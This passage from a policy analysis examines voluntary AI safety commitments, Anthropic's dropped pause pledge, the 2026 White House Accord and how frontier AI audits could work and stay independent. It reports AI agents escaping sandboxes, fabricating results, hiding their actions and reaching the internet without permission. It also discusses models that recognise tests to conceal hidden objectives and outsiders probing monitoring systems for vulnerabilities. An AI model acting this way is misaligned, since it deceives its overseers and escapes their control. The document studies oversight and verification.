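The commitments' scope was another weakness. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Under a literal reading, a company slightly behind the leader could release one model after another without the commitments ever applying. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best, which closed that gap but still left out any model that only matched its predecessor.

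Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, suit the business of the company making them, and be publicly verifiable. For example, each company could publish a report after six months on what it had done about each promise. The White House set up no monitoring in 2023, and more than two years later people outside the companies still mostly could not tell whether the signatories had kept their promises.

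### If-then commitments

A promise to "empower trust and safety teams" does not oblige a company to take any specific action at any specific time. If-then commitments are an attempt to fix this. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or even developing the model until they are. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and privately encouraged companies to adopt it, so he is an advocate, though he discusses the difficulties at length.

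His main example is a model that could take the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "if" is a tripwire, a capability that triggers the need for more protection. The model would reach this tripwire if its advice gave a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer could then offer the model to the public only in a form from which a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice. It would also have to store the weights securely enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not do both should not release the model, or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when it saw that the model was nearing the tripwire.

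This promise is attractive because people can agree to it without agreeing about the future. Someone who expects such a model next year can sign it expecting serious safeguards soon, while someone who thinks the model will never exist can sign it expecting to pay for little more than some tests.

But a promise that requires little sacrifice before the tripwire is also weak evidence that the company will keep it. In September 2024, Karnofsky thought that even the best models were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks of this kind. Developers were therefore promising a sacrifice they had not yet had to make, much like the government in Kydland and Prescott's example, which promises, before anyone has built a house, not to build dams.

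Somebody also has to decide whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes. Some have volunteers carry out harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but most ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. Answering those questions is much easier than guiding a novice through a whole project.

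A model that fails an easy test probably can't replace an expert. If it passes, the developer can no longer rule out the danger, but the model may only have memorized similar questions. Researchers can also get a falsely reassuring result by prompting a model badly or giving it too few tools. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards take effect when tests show that the tripwire is fairly close. That is sensible, but the company will then face its most expensive decision while the evidence is still ambiguous, and under a voluntary commitment it interprets the evidence itself.

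By September 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies along these lines. The policies differed in how much choice they left the company. OpenAI rated models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk. It promised to release a model only if it rated "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and to stop developing any model that still rated "critical" with them. Google DeepMind defined dangerous capability levels but decided case by case which safeguards each one required. If a model reached one of these levels before the safeguards were ready, the company would put it on hold "or implement additional protocols". The second option allowed the company to continue without breaking its promise.

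Around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies announced that they intended to have similar frameworks by the next summit, in France in 2025. These Frontier AI Safety Commitments spread the idea well beyond the three pioneers, but how much they would constrain a company depended on the thresholds it later chose for itself.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's voluntary promise was among the firmest. The company built its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels, modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each time its models crossed a capability threshold, the company would have to meet stricter security and safety standards.

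The threshold for the level called ASL-3 included the ability to "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". Anthropic first looked for this ability in biological weapons. For a model at that level, Anthropic had to have security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that even a state could not do so without significant expense. It also had to have strong protections against misuse, including a maximum time for responding to jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model out of its refusals. As Karnofsky summarizes the policy, Anthropic promised to pause both deployment and development as needed to keep these commitments.

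The rest of the policy depended heavily on that pledge. Security projects often run late, and a company whose safeguards are late can describe them as work in progress while it keeps training and selling its models. The pledge to pause gave Anthropic a commercial reason to finish the safeguards on time, since its product would otherwise have to wait. The pledge seems to have had some effect. Anthropic reported that its security, misuse and research teams had "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3 models.

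In February 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy. Although the company had made the promise to the public, it could withdraw it without anyone's permission.

Outsiders could reasonably interpret this in two ways. The pledge may have turned out to be a mistake. If tests can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company bound to pause may stop work over a false alarm, or feel pressure to declare that the threshold is still far away, so even a developer that sincerely cares about safety might want to replace the rule. Alternatively, keeping the pledge may have become too expensive, because Anthropic now had far more revenue to lose.

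The removal alone doesn't show which is right, because either a careful company or a careless one could have published the same revision. Anthropic's later conduct is mixed evidence, since it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April but in June did not offer to pause alone.

The company's motives matter little, though, to anyone who had relied on the pledge. If a government had put off legislation in 2024 because it expected Anthropic to pause when its safeguards fell short, by March 2026 it would have had neither the law nor the promise. An outside veto over changes to the pledge, or a long delay before they took effect, would have protected that government better.

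### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Seven months later, several of the same companies made new promises to a different president. On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now SpaceXAI), signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Those who attended without signing included Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed in 2023 and were among the six highest scorers in Wang and colleagues' study.

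The accord fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its main provisions, under which each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems
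- an internal team to make sure that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all this and receive the reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is staying with self-regulation. Basu (2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

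In some ways the accord improves on the 2023 commitments. It is aimed at companies that train and deploy frontier models, so it doesn't ask firms without models to protect model weights. It gives an outsider an ongoing role in each company and makes part of the board responsible for the outsider's findings. In 2023 the signatories promised some external testing, but nobody was assigned to check whether they kept their other promises.

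However, the auditor assesses only whether controls are operating as intended, and the company decides what is intended. A developer with a weak monitoring system that works as designed could therefore get a clean report. On June 27, for example, OpenAI's security tool raised the alarm as it was supposed to, so an auditor who checked only whether detection worked might have found nothing wrong.

The four layers also leave out some obvious safeguards. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the companies did not agree to publish them. They agreed to fix problems but not to hold back a model or halt a training run while they do so. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common, government-appointed auditor and no agreed method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also does not specify who is qualified to audit or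 what independence requires. Her company sells this kind of audit and would gain from stricter requirements, but she is right about the omission, and O'Brien and Miller noticed a similar one in 2023. Some signatories have individually offered more. For example, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access".

The government did follow up. In October, the White House's AI task force adopted a charter, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. On December 3, it met the signatories and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House's statement on what the companies agreed to:

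| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The dates help, because a company without an auditor on January 1 will have plainly missed a deadline, whereas nobody could say when a company had failed to "empower" its safety team. But the order is odd, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls those auditors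 will assess. And a company that only aims to hold a board meeting can miss the date without breaking a promise.

### The case for voluntary promises

Defenders of voluntary promises can argue that the wording matters less than the effects, because a public promise gives journalists, customers and rivals something to compare with the company's conduct. Wang and colleagues could produce their ranking only because sixteen companies had signed the same list. The companies that signed first tended to score higher, possibly because they took the promises more seriously. But most of these early signatories were large developers that publish a lot about their models anyway, so their higher scores are weak evidence that signing changed their behavior.

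The effect on staff is more convincing. A company that promises safeguards by a certain point has to hire people to build them, as Anthropic did for ASL-3. Those people have budgets, expertise and a professional interest in the work, and they can object from inside when managers want to cut corners. Some of them stay after the company rewrites its policy, so a promise can have a lasting effect even if it is dropped. That effect is hard to observe from outside, and executives can undo it through reorganizations and layoffs.

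A voluntary promise can also have legal consequences. If a company tells customers or investors that it tests every model in a certain way and then doesn't, it may be liable for deceiving them, even if no law required the tests. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public as well as endangering it. The risk of liability gives companies a reason to describe their current practices accurately. It gives them much less reason to keep promises about the future, since a company that made a promise sincerely and later changed its policy openly has a good defense against a charge of deception. It may also encourage lawyers to replace "will" with "will aim to", which reduces the company's legal risk but makes the promise less useful to others.

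Karnofsky's strongest argument is that voluntary commitments are a trial run for law. Nobody knew in 2023 how to write a good rule about dangerous capabilities, and a bad one would have been hard to repeal. If several companies try different thresholds and tests, regulators can later adopt what works. The 2023 signatories intended their commitments to last only until regulation covered the same issues, and the 2026 signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

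The American record so far gives this argument only modest support. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI built on the voluntary commitments and included mandatory requirements, but the government later rescinded it, while the voluntary commitments formally remained. In 2026, the companies were again promising to find outside auditors, without a common standard for what the auditors should do. The 2023 commitments could have been a useful trial run if someone had collected the results, but the White House never asked the companies to report any.

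Voluntary promises may even delay the law they are supposed to prepare for. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet that reported favorably on the accord, described it as an attempt to avoid "the heavy hand of regulation" while protecting Americans. If legislators accept a promise as a substitute for law, the company gets lighter regulation immediately and can still rewrite the promise later. Legislators could avoid this by passing a law at the outset that automatically triggers mandatory audits if a signatory misses its deadline or weakens its terms. Companies could then keep their freedom to experiment as long as they kept their promises.

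## What an audit can verify, and what the auditor must see

The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire external auditors, but they have not agreed on what those auditors will examine or how. People also use "audit", "evaluation", "verification" and "certification" almost interchangeably. To see how they differ, suppose a developer claims that its security software detects any AI agent that tries to leave a test environment, and that staff then stop the run within an hour.

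Verification establishes whether the claim is true. An inspector could compare the alarms in the company's logs with the times at which staff stopped the runs. If one run went on for a day after an alarm, the claim is false. An evaluation measures how well the safeguard works, or judges it against a standard. A tester might have agents try 50 ways of escaping and find that the software detects 46 of them. The tester might also conclude that an hour is far too long to wait before stopping a run, because an agent can do a lot of damage in ten minutes. The company's claim can therefore be true even if the safeguard is inadequate.

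In an audit, an outside party does both kinds of work, using logs and systems that the public can't see. In certification, a recognized body also declares that the safeguard meets a published standard. The declaration usually holds for a fixed period, and the body can withdraw it. A bank could then rely on the certificate without reading the audit. But the certificate's value depends on the standard behind it, and AI has few mature standards. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe even the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors as nascent.

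Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building audits around verification, with outside evaluators trying to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims. This forces the company to make its claims precise enough to be proved wrong. But if a developer makes no claim about a risky server, the auditor has nothing to verify about it. Brundage and colleagues avoid this problem by including evaluation in their definition of an audit, so the auditor also judges the company against regulations, industry practice and its own policies.

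### Why the auditor should examine the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* has more than 40 authors. Some work at METR and Apollo Research, which do outside assessments and would probably get more work if developers followed the paper's advice. The paper calls for auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI. To assess these, the auditor would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions.

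The scope is this broad because an auditor who is right about one model can still be wrong about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions and versions customized for particular customers, and the best-known one may be the best behaved. An auditor who tested only ChatGPT in July 2026 could have truthfully praised its guardrails while research models were running elsewhere in the company without them.

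Three other abstraction errors are common. A company can leave a model unchanged but give it a new tool or loosen a filter, so that the old test results no longer apply. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when other software lets it carry out a long chain of steps. And a company may protect its public service well but its model weights badly, so that anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the protections the auditor assessed.

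Hardware records help show what else is running. With a complete account of what every chip was doing, OpenAI might have found the version of its research model that it overlooked in July sooner. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company that can't account for its computing power may not understand its own activities or may be misleading the auditor.

### Four levels of assurance

The more thorough an audit is, the more an outsider can conclude from it. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each higher level requires more access and time, and relies less on the company's word.

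| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible when (as of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Much of what the company states about its training and organization | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing power, decisions and past incidents; interviews across the company | That nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
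| AAL-3, high | Several years | The weights of all models; detailed logs and computing records that are hard to falsify; any other area of concern | Little, since the audit also looks for deliberate deception | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough to understand all the company's systems, hardware and decision-making | Nothing important, since the audit should catch active attempts to deceive | Not yet |

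An AAL-1 auditor mostly tests one system for dangerous abilities and reads what the company provides. An AAL-2 auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests, asks staff whether decisions follow the written procedure, and uses statistical methods to check that the model under audit is the one customers get.

Repeating a random sample of tests is much more likely to reveal widespread carelessness than a few faked results. Suppose a company has run 200 safety tests and the auditor repeats ten of them at random. If sloppy work has spoiled 40 of the 200, the auditor has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If the company has faked only the four that matter most, the chance falls to about 19%. Choosing the most important tests instead would help, but a company that guesses the auditor's choice can prepare for it.

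Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all companies whose models are within about a year of the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They described AAL-1 as the peak of practice at the time. Even at AAL-2, a determined company could probably deceive its auditor. In the condition *p* × *F* + *R* > *G*, an AAL-2 audit raises *p*, the chance of detection and punishment, much more for mistakes than for deliberate concealment.

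That would still be a large improvement. An AAL-2 auditor reviews records of past incidents and logs of who escalated what to whom, which would probably have covered OpenAI's June 27 alarm. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that staff hid the alarm from others in the company.

Each level also combines time, access and scope, which don't always go together. METR and Redwood's six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack was shorter than an AAL-1 audit, yet it covered what the agents had thought and written to one another during a real incident, which the AAL-1 description doesn't include. It also left out OpenAI's own response, which an AAL-2 auditor would want to see. Anyone reading an audit should ask about time, access and scope separately and not rely on the level alone.

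### What each kind of access reveals

In 2024, most outside testers could only send queries to a model and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should also be able to study and retrain the model itself, and to see the code, data and documents behind it. They suggested ways to allow this without handing over the weights, such as having auditors work on the company's premises. Developers have since moved some way in that direction. The kinds of access can be roughly ordered from least to most extensive.

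| Access | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | Whether an ordinary user can get dangerous help | What the model can do without filters, and what other models the company has |
| Queries with filters off and the model's reasoning visible | Abilities that the filters conceal, and some of the reasons for its actions | Anything that the tests fail to provoke |
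| Weights and internal activity | Whether a little retraining brings out a dangerous skill, and signs of deception that don't appear in the answers | How the company uses the model |
| Training records | Which behavior the company rewarded, and where a bad habit may have come from | Whether staff noticed the habit and what they did |
| Transcripts and logs from inside the company | What agents did in real work, and how quickly people responded to alarms | Anything that nobody recorded or that somebody deleted |
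| Private staff interviews | How decisions are really made, and where else to look | What staff don't know or won't say |

A higher level of access does not replace the lower ones. To check a developer's claim that it can stop a run within an hour, the auditor needs logs and interviews, and querying the model would not help. To check whether a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, the auditor mainly needs to query it with the filters off, and perhaps needs access to the weights.

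Apollo Research makes a similar point about timing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also notes that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the events of July support it, since the models involved were research models under test.

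Some of the best evidence for giving auditors deeper access comes from attempts to break the companies' monitoring. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent-monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks on OpenAI's system and also found a number of vulnerabilities. Outsiders with access only to the public models could not have tested these systems.

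METR also examined the use of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave it non-public information and access to their most capable internal models. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Some of the agents escaped from sandboxes, made up results or tried to hide what they had done. Other incidents may have gone unrecorded.

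Investigating such an incident takes more access than counting it, because logs record only what the agent did on one occasion. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. They could then change the circumstances to see whether the agent would have gone further, and search the training data for where the behavior came from.

### What the companies have granted

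Anthropic began giving METR what it calls employee-like access in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (the design of its network).

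METR can study how Anthropic's staff use agents, but without customer data it will see much less of how outsiders misuse them. Without access to the models' architecture, it may also struggle to run its own analysis of what happens inside them. Excluding privileged information is normal in other industries, but a company may well give its lawyers its most candid account of an incident.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Anthropic is building three tiers of access, with SecureBio in the lowest and METR in the highest. A headline about a developer's "independent evaluators" could therefore refer to reviewers of one chapter or to six people working in the developer's offices.

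The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that all developers let evaluators interview staff in private, publish on time, and tell the public what they were not allowed to see. Privacy matters because an engineer who thinks a colleague ignored an alarm is unlikely to say so in front of a manager. Disclosing the limits on access also helps, since readers otherwise tend to assume that the auditor looked everywhere and found nothing.

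On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, considers them credible partners and the planned investigations valuable. But he argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September, though he thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its weaker commitment under the White House accord.

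Both companies could start from a list that the research institute GovAI published in September. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends covering at least three areas, all of which would have been relevant in June and July: the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models.

Deep access creates a security risk, because anyone who holds a developer's secrets becomes another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on the developer's own hardware reduces this risk, and GovAI lists stronger security controls as an advantage of embedding evaluators.

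### Can tests of behavior show that something is absent?

More access would not solve every problem if auditors used it only to run more tests of the same kind. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests cannot verify some safety claims at all.

The argument starts from laws and policies adopted by governments between 2019 and early 2026, which increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control, and lacks catastrophic abilities. Auditors mainly look for that evidence by giving the model tasks and recording what it does. But a model may behave differently during testing. If it conceals an objective throughout the tests, it leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Such a record, however long, therefore cannot establish that the objective is absent.

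Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if that kind of evidence can't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. They also accept that tests of behavior are good enough for many purposes, such as measuring bias or showing that a model has some ability. For example, if a model writes a working cyberattack, nobody needs to look inside it to know that it can.

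The premise about what governments require is the easiest to dispute. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, policies and other instruments, comparing the access implicitly assumed by the evidence in each with the access independent evaluators can routinely get. They concede that this comparison involves judgment and that a company may satisfy the letter of a law with documents and self-assessment. A law that requires a developer to describe its tests doesn't necessarily require proof that the model has no hidden objective. The danger is that officials and customers will later treat the description as proof.

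The premise about how auditors work is now partly out of date. Seth and Sankarapu based their view of routine access on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, before METR had people inside Anthropic. An embedded evaluator may be able to read transcripts of agents doing ordinary work. Those transcripts also record behavior, but outside of tests, so they would reveal a model that behaves well only when tested, though not one that waits for a rare opportunity to misbehave.

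The two models leave the same record only if the concealment is perfect. Suppose a model with a hidden objective has a 90% chance of recognizing each test and shows the objective whenever it fails to recognize one. Over 50 unrelated tests, the chance that it never slips is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so a clean record would be strong evidence against a hidden objective. But if all 50 tests share some giveaway, such as an unrealistically tidy file system, the model may recognize them all, and the 50 tests would provide little more evidence than one. Testers rarely know how similar their tests look to the model, so they can't reliably estimate how strong the evidence from a clean record is.

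So Seth and Sankarapu are right that behavioral tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden objective, but varied and realistic tests can greatly lower the probability that it has one. Apollo Research (2026) gave a more moderate warning in May that, without deeper access, outsiders may soon find it difficult to verify rigorous claims about loss of control. That seems closer to the truth, though it offers little reassurance to anyone who must decide about a model now.

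Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of evidence from inside the model to existing audits. The first comes from linear probes, simple detectors that learn to recognize patterns in a model's internal activity, such as those that accompany deception. The second comes from activation patching, in which researchers alter the internal activity to see which parts change the answer. For the third, researchers compare the model before and after training to find out what the training did.

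In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. An auditor who used such a probe on real traffic would still get many false alarms. If 100 out of a million responses were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. Probes also learn from known examples of deception, so they might miss unfamiliar kinds.

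Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that methods for looking inside models are not yet mature enough to fill the gap. For now, it makes sense to rely on promises that an auditor can check. Nobody can currently verify a developer's claim that its model has no hidden objectives. A promise to monitor every internal agent and stop any agent within an hour of an alarm is more limited, but there will be a record of whether the developer kept it.

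### Testing a secret model in sealed hardware

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models, while auditors worry that developers will train on the test questions or submit a tamer model than the one they sell. *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes addressing both worries with trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to look into.

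The developer and the auditor first agree on a program to run the tests, and both inspect it. They load it into the sealed area, where the chip computes a fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key from its manufacturer, and both sides check the signature to confirm which program is running. The developer then sends in the model and the auditor sends in the questions, both encrypted. The program runs the tests and releases only the score, along with signed fingerprints of the model and the questions.

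The auditor tests the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. If the developer later serves the same model from sealed hardware, customers can compare fingerprints to confirm that they are using the model that passed. An ordinary audit at AAL-2 offers only statistical evidence of this.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download. A frontier model is much harder to seal because it runs across many chips, and the seal has to cover all of them and the connections between them. The developer, or a cloud company it pays, also usually controls the machines physically. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from sealed hardware that they could physically tamper with, so the method protects less well against a determined owner than against an outside thief.

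Even a perfect seal would guarantee only that a particular model got a particular score on a particular set of questions. The questions could still be poor, and the objections to tests of behavior would still apply. The fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover the filters and tools around the model unless the developer seals those too. Above all, the developer chooses which model to submit, so a sealed test would reveal nothing about any other models the company is running.

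### How soon an audit goes out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true.

For the claim about escaping agents, an auditor might write that the finding holds until an agent escapes or the company changes its detection software, connects the test environment to a new server, or tests a model much better at cyberattacks. A fixed expiry date is simpler but cruder, since the finding could become invalid the next day or remain sound for a year. With conditions, somebody has to notice when one is no longer met. If the auditor relies on the company to report the change, the finding again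 depends on the company's honesty. Automatic monitoring helps, and so would the fingerprints from sealed hardware, which change whenever the model does.

Different parts of a company also change at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues suggest occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and continuous automated checks on settings that can change within hours. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly concludes that, for judging the risk from misaligned models, periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising than a single assessment of each model when it goes on sale.

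METR's work shows how quickly an assessment can become outdated. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on May 19, and it covers February 16 to March 16. OpenAI says its agents reached the internet without permission as early as May 26. When the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, the conditions the report described were nearly four months old. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on October 20 and November 5. By then, METR had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

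A careful audit takes time, and a rushed one may be worse than a late one. But an annual audit of particular models would often describe products that most customers had stopped using, since developers such as Anthropic earn most of their revenue from recent models. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

Even a quarterly report would have come too late in the summer of 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face came only two weeks after the June 27 alarm. GovAI also calls for clear ways to escalate urgent findings. An embedded evaluator who disagreed with the decision to let the run continue would have needed them, because there would have been only days to reach someone who could overrule it.

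## Whether an auditor can stay independent of the company

An embedded evaluator who learns that staff have dismissed an alarm can tell someone with the power to act. But if the company chose the evaluator and can replace it next year, the evaluator has a reason to play down the alarm or not report it. Financial auditors face the same conflict. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work in 2000. If Andersen had refused to approve the accounts, it would have risked losing both kinds of fees.

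Whether an auditor is independent depends on five questions, and the answers can be good on some and bad on others:

- Who selects the auditor?
- Who pays?
- Who sets the scope, meaning what the auditor examines and whom it talks to?
- Who decides what the auditor may publish?
- Who can end the work?

A nonprofit funded by donations doesn't need the company's money. But if the company chooses what to audit, the nonprofit may spend months examining a system that works well while the problems are elsewhere. The right to publish everything is also of little use if the company can end the audit early.

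Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem and thinks only of its own interests. It will report the problem if

*q* × *L* > *r* × *V*

Here *V* is what the auditor expects to gain from future work with the company, and *r* is how much a critical report raises the chance of losing that work. *L* is what the auditor would lose if it hid the problem and someone else exposed it, and *q* is the chance of that.

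If an auditor's future work for a company is worth $10 million and a critical report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, candor costs the auditor $3 million on average. If being exposed for staying silent would cost it $20 million but has only a 5% chance of happening, silence costs $1 million on average, so the auditor stays silent. Rechecking the auditor's work often enough to raise the chance of exposure above 15% would change this. Alternatively, a regulator could take the choice of auditor away from the company, so that a critical report no longer raises the auditor's chance of losing work.

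### When factories could no longer choose their auditors

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tried both remedies together in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution every year and report to the state's environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

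The experiment covered 473 factories and lasted two years. The researchers randomly picked about half of the factories for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- Each factory got an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factory no longer paid them.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
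- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a factory complied when it did not. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. That suggests the old system gave ordinary firms a reason to lie, and that the problem was not simply a shortage of honest auditors in Gujarat.

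Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity and mostly saved such penalties for extreme cases. Under the White House accord, by contrast, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so there is less reason to expect honest reports alone to change what an AI developer does.

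Because the researchers made the changes together, nobody can tell how much each one contributed. The back-checks might have produced most of the effect, or they might have achieved little if factories had still chosen their auditors. A government that copied only the cheapest change could not count on the same result.

### What carries over to a field with few auditors

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. If five developers each paid $20 million a year into a fund, a public body could spend $100 million on audits without any developer paying its auditor directly. Some bank supervision in the United States is already funded in a similar way. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets most of its budget from fees it charges the national banks it supervises, but a bank cannot choose to pay a more lenient examiner instead.

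Random assignment is harder, because AI auditors specialize, whereas Gujarat's were largely interchangeable. SecureBio works on biology, Goodfire on the inner workings of models, and METR on what agents do. A draw from all auditors could send a biologist to inspect network security, while a draw from the relevant specialists might have only one or two names in it. Auditors also need access to extremely valuable secrets, so a developer would want some right to refuse a person who posed a security risk. A workable rule might let it refuse one candidate if it gives a written reason to the body making the draw.

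Even if auditors were assigned at random, they could have other reasons to please the developer. Suppose a state randomly picked one of four qualified auditors for each developer every year. An auditor's report would not affect its one-in-four chance of returning to the same developer, but its staff might still want jobs there, or its managers might want a joint research project. For a research nonprofit, the most valuable part of *V* may be access to models that few outsiders can study, and paying it from a central fund would not remove that incentive.

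Back-checks suit some claims about AI much better than others. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the smoke from the same chimney. A second team at an AI company could compare a sample of alarms with the times when staff stopped the runs. But two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a model conceals an objective. If a regulator paid them more for agreeing, each team would have a reason to guess what the other would say.

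### METR's terms at Anthropic

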